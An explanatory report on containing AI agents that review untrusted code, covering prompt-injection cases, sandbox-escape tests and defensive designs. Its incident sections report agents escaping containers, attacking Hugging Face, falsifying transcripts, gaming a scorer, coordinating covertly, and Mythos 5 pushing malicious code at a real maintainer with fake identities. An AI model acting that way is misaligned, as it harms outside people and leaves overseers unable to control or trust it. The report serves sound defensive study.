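| Asking for a security review (AI Now) | The agent, with the classifier's approval | A deliberate decision to run the sample, in a place prepared for it |
| Opening a repository (Manifold) | The software around the model | Certainty that looking at a sample never starts it |
| Setting up a project (0DIN) | The agent, during the set-up | Limits on the project even after it has passed inspection |

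### When the reviewer runs the sample

The agents in the AI Now case treated running the program as part of the review, and ran it on the machine where they were working. Running it was not in itself a mistake, since professional malware analysts often run a sample before reading much of its code. But analysts make a deliberate decision to run it and have a disposable machine ready.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that the attack worked on a standard installation of either product, with three Claude models and GPT-5.5.

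Both companies had designed their classifiers to stop this, but the classifiers failed to recognise a case of it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists running code cloned from external repositories among the actions that the classifier blocks by default. Trębacz and colleagues list running untrusted code among the actions that the Codex reviewer is meant to refuse.

Anthropic's account of its classifier's other mistakes suggests one reason. In a test on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions without an attacker, the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. The same mistake is easy to make in a security review, because a request to check a library leaves unclear whether the agent may run any of it. A human analyst would know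 from her lab's routine, or would ask.

By default, Claude Code's classifier trusts the folder in which the session starts, according to Anthropic. That makes sense for a developer working on her own project, but in a security review the folder may well contain the sample.

The classifier does not see the contents of the files that the agent reads, so an attacker can't use text planted in them to address it directly, as they can with the agent. But the classifier also has less evidence than the agent about what an unfamiliar program does.

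Stronger models did not solve the problem. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI told Infosecurity Magazine that the more advanced models sometimes noticed inconsistencies in the hostile project and ran the program anyway. If so, they read the project well enough to find grounds for suspicion but failed to act on them. An analyst treats a detail that doesn't fit as a reason to stop. A harness could make an agent stop too, by withdrawing its permission to run anything once it has reported a suspicion.

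### When the supporting software runs it

In the Manifold case, the attacker did not need to mislead a model. According to OpenAI's advisory for Codex, reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026), the attacker's code ran outside the sandbox and without an approval prompt, with the same access to files as the user. The sandbox and approval step apply to commands the model requests. The model had not requested this one, so better training would not have stopped it from running.

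This resembles the flaws in antivirus products that NIST warned about in 2013. The analyst only looks at the sample, but one of her tools mishandles it. Developers can fix such flaws once they know of them. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* reports that the developers of Claude Code, Cursor and Goose had released patches before Manifold published its findings. The Codex flaw is also limited because, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-19592*, an ordinary Git clone does not copy the setting involved.

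Manifold found another flaw in Cursor that did not have this limit. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, an ordinary copy of the repository was enough to trigger it. The flaw let the repository run code through a feature meant to keep the agent away from the developer's working files.

Coding agents commonly ask whether the user trusts a folder before starting work in it. Anthropic describes such a dialog in Claude Code. The question is useful only if nothing from the folder runs before the user answers, and in this case something did. Even when the dialog works, it suits security reviews poorly, because someone who opens a repository to find out whether it is safe doesn't yet know whether to trust it. She needs a way to examine the code without trusting it.

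### When there is nothing to find yet

The 0DIN case is harder to blame on bad judgement or a faulty tool. A reviewer could have read every file correctly and still passed the repository, because the inspection covered only what the repository contained at the time. According to Tom's Hardware, an attacker would have gained control of the developer's account, including passwords, keys and documents, and could have installed more malware to keep that access.

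Malware analysts know this problem from samples that receive their later stages from the attackers days after the first infection. They keep a sample isolated for as long as it runs, however harmless the first stage looked. Many companies, by contrast, scan a software package once, and if it passes, developers install it on computers that hold real credentials.

A review agent can reduce the risk by stating exactly which version it examined and what the project relies on outside its own files. But it can't vouch for what those dependencies will contain later, so a clean review is a poor reason to loosen the restrictions the project runs under.

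### Why approval becomes a habit

Developers could require a person to approve every command instead of using a classifier, but people who see many harmless requests tend to stop reading them closely. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts.

That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests deserve approval. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The other 720 went to the automatic reviewer, which refused seven. A person making the same decisions would approve about 100 requests for every refusal, and it is hard to stay alert for something that rare.

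An experiment by Anthropic gives more direct evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. According to the software developer Simon Willison, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary permission prompts partway through each session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own computers, because they had less to lose and may have assumed that a paid study was safe. They were also not malware analysts, who know from the start that the sample is probably hostile. Anthropic published the result to support making the classifier the default. But the gap is so large that these objections probably don't explain all of it. Asking a person about every command seems to protect ordinary developers much less than it appears to.

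Frequent prompts also lead people to remove the protection altogether. Trębacz and colleagues report that some users switch to a mode with no sandbox. A sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which covers almost any Python script. Claude Code ignores such broad rules when its classifier handles approvals, although Anthropic concedes that its list of these rules will never be complete.

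A human analyst avoids most of this by deciding once to run the sample and then relying on the machine's isolation instead of approving each thing the sample does. An agent that asked permission once, before first running anything from the repository, would be closer to professional practice than one that asks 720 times.

### The case against using agents for this work

The AI Now Institute draws a much stronger conclusion from its demonstration, arguing that no change to the model will fix the flaw because the design of language models keeps them from telling untrusted data apart from instructions. The institute thinks limiting the agent's autonomy may help but doubts it can fully solve the problem. It argues that human approval fails too, because people under time pressure stop intervening meaningfully. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, has also called sandboxes "notoriously insecure"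 in a TIME article about OpenAI models that escaped one.

The institute advises against any agent that reads untrusted data if at least one of these things is true:

- The agent can run arbitrary code.
- It has access to anything critical to security, including the computer it runs on.
- Its output goes into an automated process that doesn't clean it first, or informs decisions about security or safety.

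The last condition is so broad that the advice rules out even a read-only agent, since the purpose of a security review is to inform a decision about security. The demonstration doesn't support going that far, because it showed an agent running code. A read-only agent can still give a wrong verdict, as the Talos tests of planted text suggest, but that is a reason to distrust its benign verdicts. Most of Project Ire's malicious verdicts were correct, and ignoring such warnings would not improve security.

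The claim that no model can ever be fixed also goes beyond the evidence. Attacks on several current models show that the problem was unsolved in July 2026. The argument from the models' design explains why a guarantee would be hard to give, but not how rare successful attacks could become.

Mahammadli agrees with the institute that a model update won't remove the weakness. But he told Infosecurity Magazine that the danger comes from letting one process read untrusted data, run commands and have access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier to protect it. On this view, the remedy is to separate those powers.

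### What the companies promise

The researchers told both companies about the demonstration, although it fell outside the companies' policies for reporting security flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The companies' documentation and their handling of similar reports are the clearest evidence of how they view such attacks.

Anthropic tells users that auto mode, in which the classifier decides, "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. Its security documentation recommends virtual machines for running scripts and, in its advice on untrusted content, warns that no system is completely immune. When the researcher Rehberger reported a different way to get code to run in auto mode, Anthropic closed the report as informative. According to Crosley's summary in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the company replied that auto mode is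 a convenience with a best-effort classifier, and that the real boundary is isolation by the operating system together with control of network traffic.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI also decline to guarantee security. They found in their own tests that an attacker could mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Internally, OpenAI combines the reviewer with a mandatory sandbox and a network policy that blocks unwanted destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

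The institute and the companies agree that a classifier can't protect a computer from hostile code by itself, but they disagree about whether adding isolation would be enough. The analysts' experience supports the companies' view that it can be. Ruling out every fallible sandbox would also rule out most professional malware analysis, because analysts run malware every day in virtual machines, which have flaws too. They can do this because they add other precautions and leave little on the machine to steal.

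The companies' weak point is their default settings. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions in recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, but users have to turn on the sandbox themselves. Many users therefore get auto mode's best-effort classifier by default without the sandbox, which is the real boundary. Users still had to choose auto mode when the AI Now Institute published its demonstration in July. OpenAI turns on Codex's sandbox by default, which is closer to the analysts' practice, but the Manifold case shows that a default sandbox doesn't help when the code runs outside it.

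Some of Anthropic's other defaults are stricter. Its cloud sessions run in isolated virtual machines and keep the user's GitHub credentials outside them. Since a recent update, unattended runs of Claude Code start in Manual mode, where the harness denies any action that needs approval and wasn't approved in advance. A company that scans packages this way gets an agent that mostly reads files, unless someone changes the setting.

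### How often such attacks would succeed

The researchers chose cases that worked, and none of the three disclosures estimates how often an agent reviewing ordinary repositories would run hostile code. The OECD's AI incident monitor includes the 0DIN case, but the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a demonstration by researchers, with no actual victim.

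OpenCVE lists the Codex flaw that Manifold reported with a severity of 7.3 out of 10, which mainly reflects the harm an attack could do. The estimated probability that attackers will soon exploit it is below 1%, and it isn't on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Its absence from that list is only modest reassurance, because an attack on one developer's laptop could easily go unnoticed.

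The companies' own tests suggest that prompt injection rarely succeeds. Trębacz and colleagues report that the Codex reviewer stopped 99.3% of artificial prompt-injection cases involving remote code execution, theft of secrets or uploads to outside servers. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run a test with 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. According to the announcement that Willison quotes, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Willison writes that he "would love to believe" Anthropic has solved the problem.

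Sonnet 5 was also one of the models that ran the hostile program in the AI Now demonstration, which was published nine days before the cut-off for the versions Trajectory Labs tested. The two results are compatible, because Anthropic may have improved Claude Code in between, or the 72 scenarios may not have included anything similar.

The number of scenarios matters more here than the number of attempts. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of all attacks and none worked, the true share that would work could still be as high as about 4% (at 95% confidence, because 0.96^72 is about 0.05). Running each scenario ten times shows that the result is stable but provides little evidence about attacks outside the set. Attackers also don't choose at random, because they can try many versions on their own copy of the product and publish only the one that works.

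Low average rates are therefore much more reassuring for a developer whose agent occasionally encounters a crude attack than for a company that uses an agent to examine code because it suspects the author. That company should expect attacks designed for its tools, so it has good reason to either prevent the agent from running the code or give it a disposable machine with no credentials. A malware analyst would have taken roughly the same precautions with the same repository.

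## What escape tests and incidents show about isolating AI agents

A disposable machine protects its owner only if nothing escapes from it. Malware analysts have always had to contain the sample. Anyone who puts an AI agent on the machine also has to contain the agent, because it may try to escape in order to finish its task.

### Four failures called "sandbox escape"

People use the term for at least four different failures:

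- The sample gets out. Malicious code exploits a flaw in the isolation software and reaches the host computer.
- The sample steers the agent. Text in the file leads the agent to act outside the sandbox, using access that it already has.
- The agent goes outside to finish its task. Nobody is attacking it, but the sandbox blocks something it needs.
- Somebody set the sandbox up wrongly. A password, folder or connection that should have been out of reach was not.

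A malware laboratory guards mainly against the sample getting out. Analysts also expect mistakes in the set-up, which is one reason they layer their precautions. Laboratories have little need to guard against a sample that steers the analyst, because a person can ignore instructions in a file. They also have no real defence against an analyst determined to get past the network block, since she probably installed it herself.

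Suppose invoice.exe fetches its later stages from a server that the sandbox can't reach, and the agent has been told to find out everything the program does. The agent could report that it couldn't get those stages, or it could look for another route to the server. A human analyst would know that somebody had blocked the connection on purpose.

The escape tests and the two large incidents of July 2026 involved no malicious sample, so they are evidence about agents and how people set up sandboxes. They don't show how often malware breaks out of a virtual machine.

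### How well agents escape when told to

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published an escape test with the University of Oxford. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) put each agent in a container and told it to read a file outside. The container ran inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escaped it was still isolated.

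The researchers wrote 18 tasks and planted a publicly documented weakness in each. Some weaknesses were mistakes in the container's settings, and others were flaws in the software that runs containers or in the operating system's kernel. An expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need for them. Each model attempted each task five times.

In the first round, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of their attempts. They did well on tasks that would take a professional less than half an hour, but succeeded only 40% of the time at the middle level and never at the two hardest. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

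Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once. It had 40 times the token budget, so the improvement doesn't come only from a better model. It failed 14 times, each time because its own actions had crashed the sandbox. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent from doing anything more.

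Every container in the test had a known weakness, nobody was monitoring the agents, and escaping was their assignment. The results therefore show that agents can find and use a weakness, not that they can break out of a sound container. But weak settings are common in developers' tools, and the researchers made mistakes of their own. Models found four escape routes that nobody had planted, two of which relied on default login details in the surrounding virtual machine.

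There is much less evidence about sandboxes without a planted weakness. *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity tests in Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the safety report a company publishes with a model), reports that Mythos Preview failed to find a new exploit in a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. That result is now old, and three months later agents at OpenAI escaped their sandbox through a flaw nobody had planted.

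Marchand and colleagues recommend treating an ordinary container as insufficient by default. They cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use, at minimum, a virtual machine with a container inside it. The argument for this setup is based on how the software works, not on a measured escape rate. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of isolation software, points out that no equivalent test yet covers the stronger kinds of isolation.

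### Escapes that nobody asked for

An agent that can escape may not do so unless someone tells it to, but some have escaped without being told to. Marchand and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which OpenAI's o1 found a mistake in the set-up of a hacking exercise and used it to read protected files.

More recently, Anthropic reported that an outside tester saw a later model, Mythos 5.1, use a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

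An agent with permission to escape can also go too far. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes an early version of Mythos that escaped from an isolated machine at a researcher's request, then did more than the researcher had asked. Single cases can't show how often agents overstep, but two incidents in July 2026 involved enough runs for investigators to count.

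### The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. Each agent worked in its own container and was supposed to have no internet access or contact with other agents. But OpenAI had connected the containers to a shared internal service for installing software packages.

Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw involved couldn't be exploited. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. They noticed other agents' activity in the package service and began using the service as a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform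 for sharing AI models and datasets.

According to OpenAI, agents reached the public internet on July 8 through a previously unknown flaw in the package service. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. By July 13 they had run their own code on 41 production workers, the server processes that handle users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

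METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the correct answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. Agents joined the attack even after recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

Agents went outside to finish their tasks, and the set-up made it much easier. Several of the precautions that malware analysts take were missing or incomplete:

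| Laboratory precaution | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Control every route to the internet | OpenAI blocked direct connections, but agents got out through the package service |
| Restore a clean machine after each run | Each run had its own container, but the package service kept material from earlier runs |
| Keep useful credentials away from the sample | Many agents shared one login for the package service, and some used it to gain administrator rights |
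| Keep the records where the sample can't alter them | Agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated |

On July 19, after the attack on Hugging Face, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in the package service. They used the keys to regain administrator access and then took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Giving each agent a fresh container did not prevent this, because the keys were stored outside the containers, in a package service that had not been cleared of old material.

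OpenAI also had warnings, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several and failed to act on them. By OpenAI's account, agents had used the package service to reach the internet by May 26, and an internal team noticed disallowed access around that time. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On July 5, OpenAI took the service offline after finding that agents had gained administrator control of it. It fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on July 7, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

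METR's investigators, two of its own staff and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they describe those agents as often unreliable. Their counts are therefore approximate. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so those that joined the attack were a small minority. But agents could share what they learned, so one that found a way out could help hundreds of others.

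### The test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real project

AISI had an incident of its own in the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of an exercise in which seven models tried to break into a simulated network. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It kept trying for 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The agent had wrongly concluded that the project offered a way into the simulated network. It used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment,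 as a malware analyst would have. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The Hacker News warns against treating the counts of 17 and two as rates, because the report doesn't establish that the two models worked under matching conditions. AISI's figures imply that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) included such an action, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The runs also weren't independent, since some agents reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left online.

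AISI says this was not a sandbox escape. The agents worked in virtual machines and never tried to break out of them. AISI had deliberately given them internet access to download tools and had turned off the developers' filters against misuse. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it didn't reconsider quickly enough. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its limits.

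The traffic filters that analysts use when they give malware a live connection would have done little here, because a message to a software maintainer looks like ordinary use of a public website and the harm depends on its content.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigates what caused the behaviour that AISI's safeguards encountered. During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as simulated characters. The researchers recreated the situation with simulated tools, starting from a summary of the agent's work just before the attack. They added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

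When asked directly whether an attack would harm a real person, Mythos 5 answered correctly more often as the evidence accumulated. It continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. They call this "motivated reasoning", because the model's mistakes about the evidence always supported continuing the attack. Asking an agent whether it understands its limits is therefore a poor test of whether it will keep to them.

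The researchers also tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 100 simulated scenarios to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
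| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring because a model that stops when it can't find a way to proceed may go ahead if the task is easier or the model is more capable. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because 89% of its runs included a statement by the model that its tool results were fabricated.

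### What a clean result means when the model suspects a test

Recent models often notice signs of a test, much as evasive malware detects a sandbox. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure comes from the work behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

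If suspecting a test makes a model more careful, its good behavior in that test is weak evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, just as a file's harmless behavior in one run is weak evidence that the file is safe. Suppose that, across 1,000 scenarios, a model suspects a test in 960 and breaks out of its limits in 20 (2%). There are at least two possible explanations for that 2% rate.

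| | Suspects a test | Doesn't suspect a test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Violations if suspicion makes no difference | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Violations if suspicion prevents them all | 0 | 20 | 20 |

If suspicion makes no difference, the company can expect violations in about 2% of real tasks. If suspicion prevents every violation, the rate among unsuspecting runs is 50%, and the rate in real tasks may be closer to that. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by reporting separate rates for suspecting and unsuspecting runs, but the 40 unsuspecting runs give only a rough estimate. Those 40 scenarios may also differ from the others in ways that affect the model's behaviour.

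Published results rarely include that comparison. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post (cheema, 2026), discusses an audit in which Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

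The same problem makes the improvement since Mythos 5 hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they recognise the test. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) in 2% of runs. Anthropic's later models mentioned this much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment. Both explanations could be partly right.

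The comparison with evasive malware has limits, though, because a model can suspect a test without hiding anything. A model that writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test, and then keeps to its limits, might have kept to them anyway. The 96% figure also counts runs in which Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility, but it may not have been convinced or changed its behaviour. According to cheema, Anthropic's guidance says its models can flag a suspected test but should behave as if the consequences may be real.

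Malware writers add checks for analysis environments in order to mislead analysts. A model may come to treat some situations as tests without anyone having planned it, because it has learned what tests look like and many test scenarios do look artificial. Analysts can find and remove the check in a malware sample, but they can't remove the model's tendency by deleting a line of code.

Malware that detects a sandbox usually goes quiet, but a model that thinks it is in a simulation may behave worse because it decides that an attack would hurt nobody. Mythos 5 reasoned this way about a real maintainer. A simulated test can therefore overstate the danger if the model thinks nothing is real, or understate it if the model thinks researchers are checking its conduct.

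Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Malware analysts treat sandbox runs similarly, because they learn much more from malicious activity than from its absence. Varying the test conditions can help with models, as it does with malware. When the researchers changed the evidence that the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 kept attacking.

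The agent in this incident also wrote evasive malware in the ordinary sense. According to The Hacker News, the code it tried to add was built to stay inactive where somebody might notice it, so it could have evaded detection in a sandbox.

### What isolation can still do

Isolation is weaker with an agent inside, mainly because analysts design their set-ups assuming that only the sample will try to escape. A capable agent can spend days examining everything it can reach, including services that nobody considered part of the sandbox. Mythos 5 worked on its target for more than a day, whereas most analysts in the 2021 interviews stopped a sample within five minutes.

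Updating software quickly also matters more. Analysts rely on prompt updates to protect them from known flaws, and they accept some risk from unknown ones. OpenAI's agents found several unknown flaws in a single product within weeks, so it is now risky to rely on a sandbox that depends on one piece of software having no such flaws.

Detection was slow in both incidents. AISI's agents began acting outside their limits on July 25. Its security team noticed on July 28 and stopped all the runs within an hour. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on July 8, but the alert that led to its response came on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. General security monitoring caught both incidents, and neither organisation had a monitor that stopped the agents as they acted. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies tightened containment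 quickly after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control hasn't improved as quickly.

Some layers of isolation did limit the damage. One OpenAI agent took control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to reach the internet directly, but the company's network controls blocked the connection. The agent got out only through the package service, and without that service the attack might well have ended there. AISI's virtual machines also kept its agents away from AISI's other systems, but no agent tried to break out, so this is only weak evidence of how strong the virtual machines were.

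It also helps to keep the model outside the sandbox. The *Claude Mythos Preview system card* reports that, in the escape Yalvaçer describes, the sandbox the model controlled was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Taking over the sandbox therefore didn't give the model control of its weights.

After the incident, OpenAI required a small virtual machine for every such workload and removed the package service from the research environment. It also blocked all outgoing connections at first. These measures are close to the strictest set-up in a malware laboratory. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

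That standard is easier to meet for a security-review agent than for an agent in a hacking exercise. Its operator can install the decompilers in advance, copy in the sample and then close every connection except the one that carries the agent's commands and results. The agent then needs no package service, internet access or credentials. The drawback, which analysts already accept, is that a sample waiting for commands from its server may do nothing.

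## Tests of safeguards built around the agent

A sandbox with no credentials and no open connections limits the damage no matter what the model inside it decides. Some of the analysts' other rules can be built into the software around the model, and researchers have tested several versions.

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted code that steals a secret in 20 real repositories and gave Codex ordinary development tasks there. The code stole the secret in 45.5% of runs when the task was to run the project's tests, but in 8.6% when it was to fix a reported bug. An agent fixing a bug inspects code more selectively, so it is less likely to execute the planted files.

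In some runs the agent was also given written security rules, such as a ban on executing unverified code. It then warned the user more often, but successful thefts did not fall significantly, often because the warning came too late. A harness that blocks a command before it runs doesn't depend on the agent noticing the danger in time.

### A reader that cannot run anything

Like TTPDetect, some other systems keep a model from running a sample by giving it no tool that can. OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026) describes a review workflow of this kind. It looks for vulnerabilities rather than malware, and works in five steps:

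1. An ordinary Python program downloads an approved list of source files at a fixed version and checks their hashes.
2. The program runs two static scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, which search code for known insecure patterns. It merges their reports into a list of possible problems.
3. A manager agent assigns each problem to a specialist agent for authentication, injection attacks or configuration. The specialists receive extracts from the verified files and have no tools.
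4. A validator agent, also without tools, judges each problem again from the source code.
5. The Python program checks that the specialists reviewed every problem exactly once and that the evidence still matches the verified files.

OpenAI instructs the agents to treat repository text as evidence and never as instructions. A model may not comply, but the most a misled specialist can do is return a wrong assessment.

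In OpenAI's saved run, the scanners reported ten possible problems in five files from two deliberately vulnerable projects. The agents confirmed six, dismissed two and left two unresolved. OpenAI doesn't report how many of these judgements were correct, so the run illustrates the workflow but doesn't measure its accuracy. The agents review only what the scanners flag, and Semgrep, one of the scanners, had only five rules.

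Some reviewers need a command line, for example to search a large repository. The harness then has to recognise which commands only read. *ParseGap* (2026) compares several programs that make this decision, using 161 commands that only read and 316 that do more. Its own checker, ShellPlan, held up 12 of the read-only commands (7.5%) and let through none of the other 316. The check in a recent version of Codex held up 37 read-only commands (23%) and let through two of the others. Vendors' checkers that held up fewer than 4% of the read-only commands let through between 12 and 53 of the others.

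Codex can also enforce the limit through its sandbox. OpenAI's Codex documentation (*Auto-review*) describes a read-only setting and another that also allows changes in the workspace.

### Separating the reader from the actor

An agent needs tools to fix a bug, so some designers keep the tools away from the model that reads untrusted text and give them to a second model that can't read it. Willison described an early version of this design in 2023.

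In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) measured the downsides of the separation. They took 232 bug-fixing tasks and inserted into each bug report an instruction telling the agent to create or delete a file.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One agent reads the report and acts | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Two agents that cannot communicate | 0% | 0% |
| Twin Agent, which allows short hints | 62.5% | 0% |
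| Twin Agent against attacks designed for it | 62.5% | 4.7% |

Completely separating the reading agent from the acting agent stopped every attack, but it also kept the acting agent from getting a description of the bug. Twin Agent lets the reading agent send hints of up to 100 characters, and a detector blocks any that look like an attack. The length limit relies on the researchers' observation that successful prompt injections against recent models tend to be long.

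In the attacks designed for Twin Agent, the planted text could make the reader pass on a malicious hint every time, but the acting agent carried out the malicious action in only 11 of the 232 tasks. When the researchers reran each of those 11 tasks five times, no attack succeeded. Twin Agent cost about twice as much per task as the ordinary agent.

Twin Agent also lost some usefulness on AgentDojo, a set of office and personal tasks. It solved about as many tasks overall as an undefended agent, but its success on tasks in the chat program Slack fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. CaMeL, an older design that plans its actions before reading untrusted text, solved 30.9% of the AgentDojo tasks, about half as many as Twin Agent. Hu and colleagues had limited CaMeL to fewer retries, which lowered its score by a few points.

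These results don't transfer directly to security reviews. In the bug-fixing test, only the bug report was hostile, so the acting agent could safely read the repository. A repository under security review may itself be hostile, so an acting agent that reads it is no longer shielded from hostile text.

*L3M* (2026) describes a narrower channel. A fixed program gives an untrusted web page to a fresh model that has no project files or network access, and asks it one question. The program passes on only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats any other reply as "unclear". A page that takes control of the model can therefore change only which of these words the program passes on. In a malware review, that would protect the computer but not the verdict, because an attacker may only want to turn a "yes" into a "no".

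### Tools that ignore the sample's settings

Development tools often take their settings from the project they open. In a security review, this gives the sample's author some control over how the tools behave. The flaws Manifold disclosed show how serious this can be.

In OpenAI's workflow, the Python program selects the scanners, and Semgrep uses rules supplied with the workflow. The program also stops the review if a scanner misses any approved file, including when something in the repository caused the scanner to skip it.

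Coding agents usually trust the project more than this. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code reads AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md. Both files contain instructions for agents, and in a suspicious repository the attacker may have written them.

Agent skills have a similar problem. A skill is an add-on package of plain-language instructions, often with scripts, that an agent follows using whatever access it already has. A skill's author can list tools that the agent may use without asking. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and found that nothing checks this list against what the package can do. Only 770 skills listed any tools, and 59% of those lists understated what the skill could do. In at least one major agent, the list removes confirmation prompts but doesn't stop the skill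 from using other tools.

### A disposable machine for every command

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the analysts' routine of saving and restoring a machine to each command a coding agent proposes. Its system, Caper, saves the state of a container that has no network access, runs the command there and holds back the output. A fixed program summarises which files changed, which connections the command attempted and whether it read stored credentials. A separate model compares this summary with the user's request, and Caper either keeps the result or restores the saved state.

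Caper runs the command before judging it because a command's text can reveal very little about what it will do. The same rebuild command might delete temporary files in one repository and the source code in another. To test this, the researchers wrote 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked for also destroyed a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command.

| Check on commands | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
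|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's reviewer without the summary | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the summary, Caper's reviewer prevented much of the harm only by blocking most of the harmless twins too. The researchers ran auto mode with a different classifier model from Anthropic's, so its figure may not match that of the product people use. But when they replaced only that set-up's approval step with Caper, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

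Caper also has low overhead. The sandbox adds about half a second to each allowed command, and on another benchmark the summary raised the cost of a task from 1.7 to 1.9 cents.

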